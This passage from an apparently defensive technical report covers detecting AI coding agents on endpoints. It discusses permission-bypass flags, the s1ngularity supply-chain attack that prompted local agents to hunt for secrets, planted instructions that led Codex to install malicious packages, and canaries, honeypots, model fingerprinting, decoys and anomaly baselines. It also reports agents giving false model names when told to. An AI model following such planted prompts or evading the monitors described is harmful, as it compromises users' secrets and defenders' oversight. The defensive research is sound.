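The file path adds little assurance because, in the post, Claude Code sits in the user's own application-data folder, where any program running under that account can normally create folders too. A digital signature is much harder to fake, and it lets the defender check that Anthropic published the program and that nobody has altered the file since. But a signature identifies the software, not the person or the instructions behind it, so a sound exception also needs a condition on what the command does.

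That last condition is awkward to implement because most command-line rules decide when a program starts, before the outcome is known. One solution is to match the entire harmless command, as Elastic does with the four network listings in its OpenClaw rule. Another is to hold the alert until the related file and network records arrive. Exact matches fail when a new version of the agent words its lookup differently, and somebody then has to update them. Until that happens, the rule raises false alarms, which is safer than hiding an attack.

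Other markers need the same caution. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Programs pass them on to the programs they start, and whoever launches a program can choose them. The Rapid7 customer nonetheless calls the identification of Claude Code "unambiguous", partly because its processes carry a variable named CLAUDECODE. In tests for *Detecting Shadow AI*, an inherited variable made an ordinary PowerShell process look like an agent. Text inside the program file can also mislead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the tampered extension that reached Cursor's marketplace in October still contained the genuine product's text and interface code, with the malicious code added at the front.

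### Stored credentials

The browser-credential rule that produced the largest share of Sophos' credential-access blocks relies on a signal from another Sophos component, not on matching text. The command line only helped the analysts understand the alert afterwards, and how much it helped varied by case.

When Claude Code listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager, the program's name and its one option described the whole action. In the GStack case, the PowerShell command line named the decryption function but did not show which saved login was involved, because the encrypted data arrived through the input stream rather than as an argument. The command line for the Python script that read browser credential stores contained little more than a file name, `decrypt_wp_pass.py`. That name is suggestive, but anyone can choose a file name, and a malicious script could have an innocuous one.

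Text rules are therefore good at catching the named tools that handle stored passwords, but poor at catching scripts that do the same thing through a programming library. A rule that flags commands listing Credential Manager entries takes little effort, and few authorised tasks should trigger it.

Collecting command lines also creates a security risk. DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* found that agent projects still pass passwords and access keys as arguments. Those secrets end up in logs that a company may keep for a long time, and an intruder who can read the telemetry may find them.

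### Permission-bypass flags

A text rule can easily catch a permission-bypass flag, because the flag is a fixed string that appears when the agent starts. On its own, the flag indicates exposure, not misuse.

Elastic lists legitimate reasons for using the flag, including isolated test machines, automated software builds and internal scripts that wrap an agent. Some developers also use it out of habit. Each start produces a separate alert, so Elastic suggests exceptions for particular machines or groups of users. It rates the rule medium severity, with a risk score of 47. Splunk ships its own rule switched off. Once enabled, the rule adds a risk event with a score of 20 for each match but doesn't open an alert. These modest scores seem right when the flag is the only evidence.

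How suspicious a bypass flag is also depends on local policy. Detection.FYI's *New Agent Skills Installation Attempt Via Node.EXE* describes a related rule, which fires when someone installs add-on skills for an agent, and recommends that each company adjust the alert level according to whether it permits agent tools. By the same reasoning, a bypass flag warrants a phone call on a production server where nobody may run agents, but on a build server it could appear hundreds of times a day in routine work.

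The program that started the agent is often more informative than the flag. A developer who types the command starts the agent from a terminal, while an automated build starts it from the build software. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Darktrace lab test in which a background service on a compromised machine kept launching Claude Code with the flag. On most developers' computers, it would be unusual for a background service to start the agent. Darktrace has not seen this technique in real attacks.

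The absence of a flag is not reassuring either, because an agent can read its approval settings from a configuration file while its command line looks normal. Elastic's instructions for analysts therefore include checking those files for recent changes.

### Intruders who use the agents already installed

Griggs of Red Canary, a company that monitors customers' computers for intrusions, writes in *Commanding attention* that intruders have reportedly used Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and Warp, an AI-assisted terminal. In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, a researcher named McCarty calls this the next stage of living off the land, because the agents are trusted programs that many developers already have.

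The best-documented case is the compromise of Nx, a popular tool for building software projects. According to the project's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, attackers used a stolen publishing token on 26 August 2025 to release malicious versions of Nx on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. These versions stayed available for about four hours. After installation, a script automatically searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools and uploaded what it found to a public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service.

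Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, shows that the script checked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and started whichever it found with a permission-bypass flag and a written request as arguments. The request was for the agent to search for files such as cryptocurrency wallets and private keys, and to write their locations to `inventory.txt`.

A command-line rule could have matched on the flag, the parent script started by a package installation, or the full request in the arguments. Ordinarily the request appears only in the agent's own log, so this is an unusual case in which process telemetry could have shown what the agent was asked to do. Elastic's flag rule would have matched the Claude and Gemini commands but not the one for Amazon Q, which isn't on its list. A rule for any agent started by a package installation, with or without the flag, would have covered all three tools and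 should have few legitimate matches.

Matching the prompt's wording would have been less reliable. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found three different prompts in the malicious versions, which by Kurmi's timeline came out within about two hours of one another. The flags and the output file name were the same in all three. One prompt told the agent that it was "an authorized penetration testing agent", meaning that it had permission to test the system's defences. Wiz connects this phrase with refusals by the models. A claim of authorisation in a command line is not evidence of permission, because the person who writes the command also writes the claim.

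The agents were of little help to the attackers. About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and the AI step extracted data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the 20,000 files that leaked this way, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets in the leak as a whole. Its sample includes only victims whose GitHub token the script had obtained, since the script needed one to publish anything, but there is no obvious reason the agents would have done better with other victims. The results also come from the models of August 2025, and current ones may be more capable or refuse more often.

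Most of the secrets came from the conventional part of the script, and some of that activity was also visible on command lines. Kurmi traced a chain from the package installation to the malicious script and then to a GitHub command that prints the user's saved token. An installer has little need for that token, so a rule that detects this chain could have caught the theft even on machines with no AI agent. But the script also copied environment variables and read npm's saved login file from inside its own process. Those actions don't start another program, so they don't produce a command line.

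When an agent follows planted instructions, a command-line scanner has even less to match. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file of apparent engineering guidelines that contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious npm package. In tests by Forever Security, the company that found the file, Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts. The resulting command is an ordinary package installation. A rule could block the package by name, but only after someone has identified it as malicious, and the campaign behind this package had gone unnoticed for about two years.

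### Actions that never reach a command line

Griggs ran three tests on Linux in which Claude Code created a file in different ways. When Claude Code used its built-in file tool, the Node.js process that runs the agent created the file directly, so the telemetry contained a file event but no new command. In the failing web server example, an agent with a similar tool for reading files could open the configuration file and take the database password without starting another program. A shell command that printed the file would leave the file's path in the telemetry.

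In the second test, Claude Code called a tool over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool ran as a separate Python program on the same machine. Its command line identified the script but didn't contain the instruction to create a file, and Griggs had to trace the chain of parent processes to link the file to Claude Code.

For the third test, Griggs moved the tool to another machine. The agent's computer then recorded only an outbound connection from the process that was already running. The tool's machine recorded a file written by a Python program that did not have Claude Code among its ancestor processes. A company that uses someone else's MCP server would not have that second record. Griggs adds that the same prompt can lead to different chains of programs depending on the agent's tools, so a rule that works in one company may miss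 the same activity in another.

DTEX found a similar gap with OpenClaw, which can run as one long-lived Node.js process that starts few shells. DTEX's monitoring software also can't observe activity inside containers, the isolated packages in which many companies run software. But agents in containers were sometimes easier to detect, because the programs that set up and managed the containers ran outside them and left their own command lines.

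Scripts hide their contents in much the same way. When Cursor tried to write to the Windows startup folder in the Sophos data, its command line contained only PowerShell's options and the path of a randomly named temporary script, which held all the instructions. Agents often save code to a file and then run it because this is convenient for anything longer than a line or two, so even an agent doing legitimate work can leave a command line that reveals almost nothing.

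File records fill part of this gap. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* covers credential files, SSH keys (which give remote access to other machines), browser data and shell settings. Its query tests file events rather than process starts, so it can catch a read or write inside the agent's own process. It would also fire on the administrator's agent if the database password were in one of the files the query covers.

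## Can the shape of a session show whether an agent, a person or a script is at work?

A rule that checks one command line at a time ignores the commands before and after it. When Sophos' product blocked Codex from downloading Python with certutil, Codex repeated the attempt and later switched to bitsadmin. The sequence shows that something was reacting to failures, which neither command would show by itself. The shape of a session is its overall timing, order, retries, breadth and style of command. Several security companies and researchers think it can reveal whether a person, a fixed script or an AI agent chose the commands.

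### The claimed differences

Ballmer (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Attacks*, describes how the three would differ in timing, order and response to failure. The article is for LimaCharlie, a company that sells security monitoring, and contains no measurements. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, adds differences in command style, which he draws from a single intrusion that Sysdig recorded. Together they give roughly these profiles:

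| | Person | Fixed script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Variable, with time to think | Fast and regular | Fast, with irregular pauses |
| Order of steps | Chosen along the way | Set in advance | Varies from run to run |
| After a failure | Decides what to try next | Stops or uses a built-in fallback | Quickly tries something else |
| Command style | Single commands at a prompt | Full output and errors saved to files | Several checks in one command, with short, labelled output |

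An agent's speed falls between a person's and a script's, so Ballmer expects an alert threshold designed for either of those to miss it.

The contrasts are plausible, but ordinary work makes them less clear. A coding agent that asks its user to approve each command has to wait for the answer, so its session includes human pauses. Agents also write and run scripts, and while a script is running, the session has a script's timing. The Codex download attempts, with their quick retries, irregular pauses and change of tools, fit the agent's profile very well, but they were legitimate.

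### Four signs in the intrusion of 10 May 2026

Clark analyses the marimo notebook intrusion that Morin also describes. The attacker used stolen cloud credentials to fetch an SSH key, then used the key to log in to a gateway server. In eight SSH sessions totalling 113 seconds, the attacker examined the server and copied an internal database. Clark assumes the attack was automated. He asks whether someone wrote the script beforehand or a language model composed the commands during the attack, and he finds four signs of a model.

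One sign is that the attacker seemed to improvise the database queries. Nothing on the gateway server identified the application that owned the database, yet the attacker copied a table named `credential` and then six tables at once. Most of the names resembled those in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, but Langflow has no `credential` table. Clark concludes that the attacker guessed the names from general knowledge of such applications, as a language model might.

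However, the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so the names could have come from that list. But the listing query, as Clark prints it, has misplaced quotation marks that should make the database reject it. If the attacker ran it that way, the names were probably guesses. Clark doesn't show the query's output, which would show whether it worked.

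Another sign is a comment in Chinese at the top of a block of commands that searched for credentials. Clark translates it as "See what else we can do." It looks like a planning note that a model writes between tool calls. Clark accepts that a person could leave such a comment, but not while sending commands from six internet addresses less than a second apart.

The attacker also formatted the output as if a program would read it. Clark lists five habits:

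- printing a line of dashes between the results of different checks
- putting six database queries into one call
- limiting listings to 30 or 40 lines
- turning off the feature that shows long output one page at a time
- discarding error messages.

Most of these habits would help a language model, which receives the output of each call as a single text and can only work with a limited amount of text. Clark concedes that any one of them can occur in a well-made human script, but he thinks all five together point clearly to AI. The evidence for the last habit is weaker than he suggests. He writes that every command discarded its errors, but two of the three database commands he prints merge them into the output. Keeping the errors would suit an agent just as well, because it could use them to correct a mistake.

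Finally, the attacker used values from earlier results in later commands. The database password came from a file the attacker had read 13 seconds before the first query. The name of the secret containing the SSH key came from a list AWS had returned 20 seconds earlier. This rules out a script that only replays fixed commands but not, as Clark acknowledges, one that can extract values from its results. A person would also do the same thing by hand.

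### Testing the inference

Timing matters to Clark's argument because he uses it to exclude a person. His statements about it don't all agree with the times he prints:

| Clark's statement | What the printed times give |
|---|---|
| The whole attack took under an hour | About 69 minutes |
| Four minutes passed between the credential harvest and the first AWS request | About 62 minutes from the start of the harvest |
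| Commands arrived at "sub-second cadence" | Gaps of 8 to 22 seconds between the five blocks shown |

Clark's own timeline also puts the first AWS request 48 minutes after the notebook session ended, not four. He may have meant the gap between that request and the first SSH login, which was almost exactly four minutes. His error about cadence is more serious. In the same passage he gives a rate of one block every ten seconds, which is much closer to the printed times. Clark doesn't print the commands from three of the eight SSH sessions, and some of those may have been closer together, but the gaps between the ones he shows were long enough for a person to paste in a prepared block.

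The six addresses don't rule out a person either. They belonged to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code at many locations and can send each request from a different one. A person typing commands through a relay on that service could appear to be in several places at once.

An agent is still the most likely explanation, mainly because all four signs occur within two minutes. But a person who asked a chatbot for commands and pasted them in could have produced the same comment, formatting and use of earlier results. Session shape can't easily distinguish that person from an agent, because a model wrote the commands in both cases.

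For a defender, the more important weakness is that Clark doesn't compare the attack with legitimate agent sessions. He compares it only with what he would expect from a scripted attack or a person at a keyboard, but an administrator's agent would probably show most of the same signs as the attack. In the failing web server example, the agent would use the password from the configuration file in its database test. The harmless Claude Code command that set off Rapid7's rule was also long and combined several checks.

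Suppose the four signs appeared in 90% of malicious agent sessions and 90% of legitimate ones. The detection rate and the false-positive rate in the precision formula would then be equal, so the share of alerts that were true would equal the base rate. An analyst who followed the alerts would do no better than one who picked agent sessions at random.

Clark recommends that defenders detect what an attacker is trying to achieve, such as reading credentials or copying a database, because an agent composes a different sequence of commands for each target. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the four signs, but it means giving up on session shape as the main signal, and authorised agents read credentials too.

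### Planted instructions and response times

A more direct test is to plant an instruction and see whether anything follows it. Sysdig did this in another marimo intrusion, on 29 May 2026. Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, reports that an error message contained a canary, a planted marker that reveals whoever acts on it. The canary mentioned another address on the server, and the intruder's software sent a request there. Clark argues that a person would have skipped the text and that only software treating the whole response as instructions would have acted on it. This is better evidence of a language model than a row of dashes, but a scanner that follows every address it finds might also have made the request, and Clark does not explain how the test ruled that out.

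The intruder's terminal software also sent back an instruction that Sysdig had hidden among invisible control codes. This shows that a program was reading the raw data, since a person at a normal screen would not have seen the instruction. However, a simple logging tool also reads raw data.

Clark's remaining evidence is similar to the evidence from 10 May. The intruder labelled the results of each check, adapted to earlier results, and tested a way of delivering files by sending the word "hello" before any real code. Clark attributes the test to an autonomous harness, but a careful programmer might do the same before relying on a new channel.

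In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) had already tried planting instructions on honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract intruders so that defenders can study them. They exposed SSH honeypots at ten internet addresses for about three months and put instructions in the login banner, the output of common commands and some files. One instruction described a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. An ordinary script could not work out the name, and a person would need several seconds to read the text and type a reply. A session that responded correctly and quickly was therefore probably an agent's.

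In laboratory tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. The public honeypots recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and only eight potential agents, or about one in a million. These figures are out of date, because the deployment took place in 2024 and intruders' use of agents has grown since.

Most of the ordinary bots in the experiment also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed could separate machines from people but not agents from scripts. One of the suspected agents often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was more likely a person who happened to follow the planted instruction, although they could not rule out a slow agent. If they were right, following the planted instruction doesn't prove that a model is present.

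A fixed threshold would also work poorly on the sessions recorded since. The coding agent that Hernández and Lo Prete captured went through its loop about once every two seconds, and the printed blocks in the 10 May intrusion were 8 to 22 seconds apart, both longer than 1.7 seconds. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the time between two commands includes the first one's running time, but a defender usually has only that combined time.

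Newer models are also more suspicious of planted instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) reused a published instruction of the same type as the honeypot's, this time to ask attacking agents which model they ran on. Across 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its true name, and every agent recognised the attempt to manipulate it. The agents still sent 27 messages to the planted address, all empty or false. A defender could have learned from these messages that a model was reading the text, but the instruction would also have exposed the decoy. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess for this, the agent went on to describe the machine as a honeypot or trap.

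### Experiments that include people

Unlike the honeypot studies, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) observed people and agents doing the same work, though in web browsing instead of on the command line. The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Seven browsing agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students performed every task three times on their own computers. A script on the website recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

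Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier that learned these patterns detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. This is strong evidence that the agents of early 2026 behaved differently from people in a browser. But Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the other 20%, so it had already seen the same agents do the same tasks. They caution that future agents may behave more like people.

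Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, worked on the harder problem of sessions with very little activity. It compares mouse events to words, because one reveals little about who produced it but even a short sequence has a rhythm and an order. It therefore trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to recognise such short sequences. Agents tended to move straight to a target and click. Akamai often found gaps of two to three seconds between their movements, which it attributes to the model selecting its next action.

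The false positives were mostly people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai considers the confusion reasonable, because these people did behave efficiently, and thinks more timing information would probably reduce it. The same problem seems likely on a server, where an experienced administrator may log in, run two commands and log out, leaving little to show that a person was typing.

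Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* reports that behaviour often changes from human to agentic and back within one browser session. The company bases this on a detector that made 206 million evaluations in one day across 73,438 website zones. A single label for such a session would be wrong for part of it. AI-assisted administration probably also mixes human and agent activity, since an administrator may type a few commands, hand the task to an agent and check the result by hand.

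These methods have limited use for a company that monitors its own servers. Administrators manage cloud accounts through web pages, but normally only the page's operator has access to their mouse movements.

### Identifying the model and the harness

Other experiments assume that an agent is at work and try to identify it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used the actions and timings that a website records to tell apart 14 models driving browser agents. Their method relies on another detector to rule out human visitors first. According to Lantern's summary of the paper, timing features contributed most, particularly how long the agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. The method is therefore vulnerable, because an agent's operator can change its timing.

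Trace, a system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, uses shell commands from a honeypot, which are closer to what server defenders can observe. As Pasquini and colleagues describe it, Trace identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions. The seven models each came from a different family, and all attacked the same hacking exercise. The test sessions came from the same distribution as the training sessions. The classifier had to choose one of the seven families, so it would label even a session typed by a person as the work of a model.

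Pasquini and colleagues set a harder test with their own system, Shibboleth. It used 15 models and seven kinds of attack task, including finding vulnerabilities and collecting credentials. In one of its traps, an agent finds an MCP server that appears to hold deployment keys. The server refuses to open a session until the agent names the model it runs on, and it rejects common false answers. It then asks for several pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a rollback note, before it releases the fake keys. A classifier compares this writing with samples from known models. The results varied greatly with the evidence used:

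| Evidence | Candidates | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Model names that the agents gave | 15 models | 84–90% |
| Writing alone | 15 models | 36–54% |
| Names and writing combined | 15 models | 90–92% |
| How the harness handled the trap | 4 harnesses | 92% |

Most of the success in identifying models therefore came from agents revealing their names, not from their behaviour. The writing does help, since accuracy was above the roughly 7% expected from random guessing among 15 models, but a defender could not rely on it alone. Accuracy was lowest on types of attack task that the classifier had not seen in training.

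The declared names also become unreliable when an attacker tells the agent to lie. In a smaller experiment with six models and one task, Pasquini and colleagues told the agents to give the name of a different real model. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Identification from writing fell only from 81% to 77%, but this test was easier than the one with 15 models and seven tasks. The combined method also failed, because it accepted any name that looked valid. When the researchers changed it to accept only names for which they had writing samples, its accuracy recovered to 79%.

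The harness test relies on details that the model doesn't control. A fake system for updating remote computers leaks three credentials in its log, each in a different format. Some harnesses hide secrets before passing tool output to the model, and they recognise different formats:

- Hermes Agent hides two access tokens but leaves a password inside a web address visible.
- OpenClaw hides that password and one of the tokens.
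- OpenCode and Claude Code hide none of the three.

If a credential comes back in a form shortened by a harness, that form can narrow down which harness it was. The trap delays its answer to one request for 150 seconds and records when the harness gives up or lets the model continue with other work. It also checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another.

The published percentages are consistent with 66 correct identifications in 72 runs. Several failures came from very short sessions with too few requests to apply the checks. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran on Claude Code, so the Claude Code result may partly reflect the model rather than the harness.

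Every session in this evaluation was an attack by a known agent. Shibboleth didn't have to distinguish attackers from people, ordinary scripts or administrators' agents, so 92% is not a detection rate for misuse, and the paper doesn't present it as one. Shibboleth is meant to track which models and harnesses attackers use, and an early deployment of the traps has recorded real attack attempts.

### Authorised staff use the same software

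Agents can also be recognised by how they do ordinary work, whether or not that work is authorised. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared how ten agents solved problems and found that the agents could be identified by their procedures. These procedures were more similar among related models and among models trained on one another's output.

A perfect fingerprinting method could establish that a session on the failing web server came from Claude Code running a particular model. But the result would be the same whether the session came from the administrator, an intruder using the same tool and model, an intruder who had taken over the administrator's own agent, or an agent diverted by planted instructions.

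Even separating agents from other software is difficult on developers' machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that agents and developers do much the same things, such as editing files, installing packages, running tests and opening encrypted connections. Package installers and testing tools also start shells, so an interpreter that has an encrypted connection and starts a shell is normal on such a machine. Home-made agents may also run for only a few seconds, leaving very little behaviour to analyse.

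Session shape is more useful when the defender already knows whether a person, a script or an agent should be at work. If nobody may run agents on a production server, a session that strongly resembles an agent's is reason to call the account's owner. If the owner claims to have typed the commands by hand, their timing and style can help to check that claim. The suspicion comes from a conflict with the rule or the owner's explanation, and the session's shape only helps to reveal that conflict.

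### Why a touched decoy is better evidence

A decoy can be much smaller than a honeypot. It might be a password file, a cloud key or a database that looks valuable but has no use in the company's work. Ballmer recommends decoys for identifying agents, arguing that an agent investigates them while a script ignores anything it wasn't programmed to look for. Tracebit, a security vendor, suggests the more useful purpose of detecting unauthorised access by people or agents, since neither has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy.

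A decoy key avoids the main problem with fingerprints, which is that an authorised agent and an intruder's agent may have the same timing and command style. Only the intruder has much reason to try a key that no task needs. A decoy could also reveal an intruder working through the administrator's own agent, or a diverted agent that is collecting every credential it can find. In the 10 May intrusion, the attacker searched several places for credentials and listed the secrets stored in AWS, so a decoy key in one of those places might have raised an early alarm.

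The argument depends on authorised sessions leaving the decoy alone. In an invented example, one session in 10,000 is malicious, as before, and half of malicious sessions touch a decoy. If one in 100,000 legitimate sessions also touches it, 10,000 sessions produce an average of 0.5 true alerts and 0.1 false ones, for a precision of about 83%. That is far better than the 0.94% in the earlier example, even though this detector misses half of the attacks. If one in 1,000 legitimate sessions touches the decoy, however, there are about ten false alerts and the precision falls to less than 5%.

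The true rate for legitimate agents is unknown and may be high. Tracebit claims that an attacking agent examines everything within reach, whereas a careful person might hesitate at something that looks too convenient. A legitimate agent may be just as thorough. An administrator's agent looking for the database settings could easily open a decoy password that a defender had put in the web server's configuration folder.

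The decoy would be better placed somewhere the agent's usual tasks don't lead. The defender can also treat reading a decoy credential as a weak signal and trying to log in with it as a strong one, because a broad file search can read a password by accident, but a login requires the agent or its user to choose that password. An agent that can't get into the real database might still try every password it has found, so an analyst would need to check what the user asked for.

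Decoys also lose value as attackers learn to recognise them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which Rouxii, an AI agent for testing security, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19% when they did not. A single decoy key among many real ones may be harder to recognise than a whole fake server, but attackers can learn to spot those too. And an intruder who asks the administrator's agent only for data from the real database does not need to touch a decoy.

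## How is a baseline of normal agent sessions built, and what makes it fail?

Timing and command style can at best identify the software behind a session. A baseline is a statistical description of normal activity, built from past sessions. It lets a defender check whether a session is unusual for the account, machine or team it came from, without knowing in advance what an attack looks like. In the failing web server example, reading a database password would be ordinary for the administrator's agent but strange for an agent in the marketing department.

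The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, favoured anomaly detection for previously unseen threats. But the interviews also suggested that anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, and that human-written signatures have generally worked better.

### From Unix impostors to behaviour analytics

Building baselines of normal behaviour is a much older method than AI agents. *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component* (Anderson, Lunt and colleagues, 1995) described a detector that compared programs with statistical profiles and gradually gave less weight to older behaviour. *Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) tested whether profiles could expose an impostor on someone else's Unix account. The researchers recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70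 people, chose 50 as account owners, and spliced commands from the other 20 into the owners' records. They trained six statistical methods on each owner's first 5,000 commands and used them to score the rest in blocks of 100. One method looked for commands the owner had never used and gave more weight to those that few other people used.

Security companies later sold the same idea as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which profiles machines and services as well as people. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, written for Splunk, Sharad argues that agents are just another entity to profile.

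### The steps

A defender who wants a baseline for agent sessions has to do the following:

1. Choose whose normal to model: a user, a machine, one agent, a team or a type of task. A narrow choice fits better but gathers history more slowly.
2. Join events into sessions, using login records, process ancestry and any session numbers in the agent's own log.
3. Choose the features to record. Useful ones include the systems a session touched, the credentials it read, programs the account had never run before, failures and retries, the volume of data and the hour.
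4. Estimate how often each feature occurs in past sessions.
5. Set a threshold above which a session raises an alert.
6. Relearn at intervals, so that the baseline follows changes in the work.

Failing to join related events can make a baseline raise more false alarms, because one familiar user can look like several unfamiliar ones. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company of 200 people whose systems produced about 415,000 log events a day, with 26 types of attack among them. Baselines for each person, device and service raised 318 false alarms a day. The number rose to 512 when 30% of the identifiers that link records were missing.

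### A worked score

Suppose a team's agents have run 600 sessions, and three of them contacted a certain outside address. The raw frequency is 3 ÷ 600. An address that no session had contacted would have a frequency of zero, which would make it infinitely surprising, so the defender adds two imaginary sessions, one with the feature and one without. This is called smoothing:

p = (n + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

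rarity score = −log₂ p

Here n is the number of past sessions with the feature and N is the total. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the feature is half as common.

| Feature of the new session | Past sessions with it (of 600) | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the web server's log | 420 | 0.5 bits |
| Opens a file that holds a password | 90 | 2.7 bits |
| Contacts a rare address | 3 | 7.2 bits |
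| Contacts an address never seen before | 0 | 9.2 bits |

A session that reads the log, opens the password file and contacts the rare address scores 10.5 bits in total, or 12.5 if it contacts the unseen address instead.

Adding the scores treats the features as independent, which they aren't. An agent that installs a package also contacts the package site and starts an installer, so the sum counts one decision several times. Long sessions also get higher totals because they contain more actions. It is better to compare sessions of similar length, or to use only the few highest scores in each.

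The 9.2-bit score also depends on the number of past sessions. An unseen address scores 6.0 bits after 60 sessions and 12.6 after 6,000. With a fixed threshold of 9 bits per feature, the detector would alert on no new addresses for about the first 510 sessions and on every new address after that. The score is also the same whether the new address belongs to an intruder or to a software project the agent needs for the first time.

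### Where to put the threshold

A common alert threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, which should flag about 1% of legitimate activity. Schonlau and colleagues set four of their methods to a 1% false-alarm rate and got between 1.4% and 6.7% on new data. The false alarms often came in long runs, perhaps because someone had started a new kind of work and kept at it.

Moving the threshold reduced one kind of error but increased the other. For the best methods, a false-alarm rate of 1% meant missing about 70% of the impostors' blocks, while a rate of 5% meant missing about 30%. If agent sessions behaved the same way and one in 10,000 were malicious, 100,000 sessions would include 10 malicious ones. The strict threshold would catch about 3 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, while the looser one would catch about 7 and raise about 5,000.

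The researchers called their test a worst case because the impostors were ordinary users doing ordinary work and the data contained only command names. Detection should improve with richer telemetry, but an intruder's agent that works much like an administrator's is close to that worst case.

A small team also has too little history to set a very strict threshold reliably. With 600 past sessions, six score above the 99th percentile, which is enough for a rough estimate of a 1% false-alarm rate. But the invented detector described earlier needed a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500 before half of its alerts were true, and 600 sessions are too few to estimate a rate that low, even with the threshold set at the highest score.

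In Canale's simulation, baselines used alone detected 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When analysts had time for no more than ten false alarms a day, baselines detected only 7%. A detector that combined the baselines' signals with those of ordinary rules, and discounted any signal that fired often, detected 49% within the same limit.

Results were much worse on real data. On 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the baselines found 37% of the activity of a red team (testers who imitate attackers), with about 32,000 false alarms a day. The combined detector raised three alerts a day and found none of the red team's activity. Millions of legitimate logins were also a user's first on a given machine, so novelty did little to distinguish attacks from normal use. The records covered logins by people and automated services, not sessions by coding agents,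 but coding agents probably produce a lot of harmless novelty too.

### When there is no history

Everything a new agent does is unusual because there is no earlier behaviour to compare it with. *Behavioral Baselines*, a practitioner's guide, repeats a recommendation from the monitoring tool Driftbase to collect at least 50 runs first. A sample of that size reliably covers only common behaviour. If an agent legitimately does something in one session out of 50, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in the first 50 sessions.

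The usual remedy is to borrow from the agent's peers until it has a record of its own:

p = (n + m × q) ÷ (N + m)

The new terms are q, the feature's frequency across the team, and m, the number of sessions that frequency counts for. Suppose 30% of the team's sessions contact the company's package server, but none of a new agent's first ten do. With m set to 20, the agent's first contact scores 2.3 bits. The earlier formula, using only the agent's own ten sessions, gives 3.6. After 200 sessions without any contact, the agent's own record outweighs the team's frequency and the score rises to 5.2.

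Schonlau and colleagues used a version of this, pulling each user's command frequencies towards the average for all users. When an account has too little data at a given hour, Canale's baselines for database reads fall back on other hours, then on the account's other tables, then on other readers of the same table.

Borrowing a team's baseline also gives an intruder's new agent the benefit of the team's good record. *Agent Behavioral Monitoring for Enterprise* (Pico, 2026) proposes more scrutiny for agents on their first runs. That seems sensible, at least for serious actions such as reading credentials, where a team's habits shouldn't be a reason to trust an unknown agent.

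### When the agent or its work changes

A new model or tool can suddenly change how an agent behaves. Canale tested comparable changes (a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday), and the baselines' false alarms rose from 317 to 393 a day.

A steady flow of new programs can also hide attacks. When 300 harmless new programs arrived each working day, the combined detector's success against attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%. The detector discounts signals that fire often, so it gave almost no weight to "program never seen before". Developers' machines may already be like this, since coding agents build and install software all the time.

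A baseline can give less weight to older data. One of the Unix methods halved the weight of its data every 5,000 commands. This works for gradual change but adapts slowly after a sudden update. A company can instead record the agent's version with every session, run a standard set of tasks on each new version before releasing it, and compare the results. Similarly, *ADR*, the system for detecting attacks on companies' agents, uses fixed versions of its own models and prompts, and its developers repeat their tests before changing any of them.

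If many agents start behaving differently on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause, but it could still be harmful. The malicious Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace would also have changed many agents at once, so the defender still has to check where the new version came from.

Some agents have no single normal pattern of activity. An administrator's agent may repair a web server on Monday and write tests on Tuesday, and a baseline broad enough to cover both will also accept a lot of other activity. Canale had the same problem with nightly backups, which raised copying traffic to about 30 times its daytime level. Baselines that ignored the hour raised ten false alerts, all during backups, and detected only 2 of 14 attacks that copied unusual amounts of data. Separate baselines for each hour detected 7 of the 14 and raised no false alerts. Canale wrote the hourly baselines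 after noticing this weakness, so the result shows that a targeted fix can work but doesn't show how well the idea would do on an unfamiliar problem.

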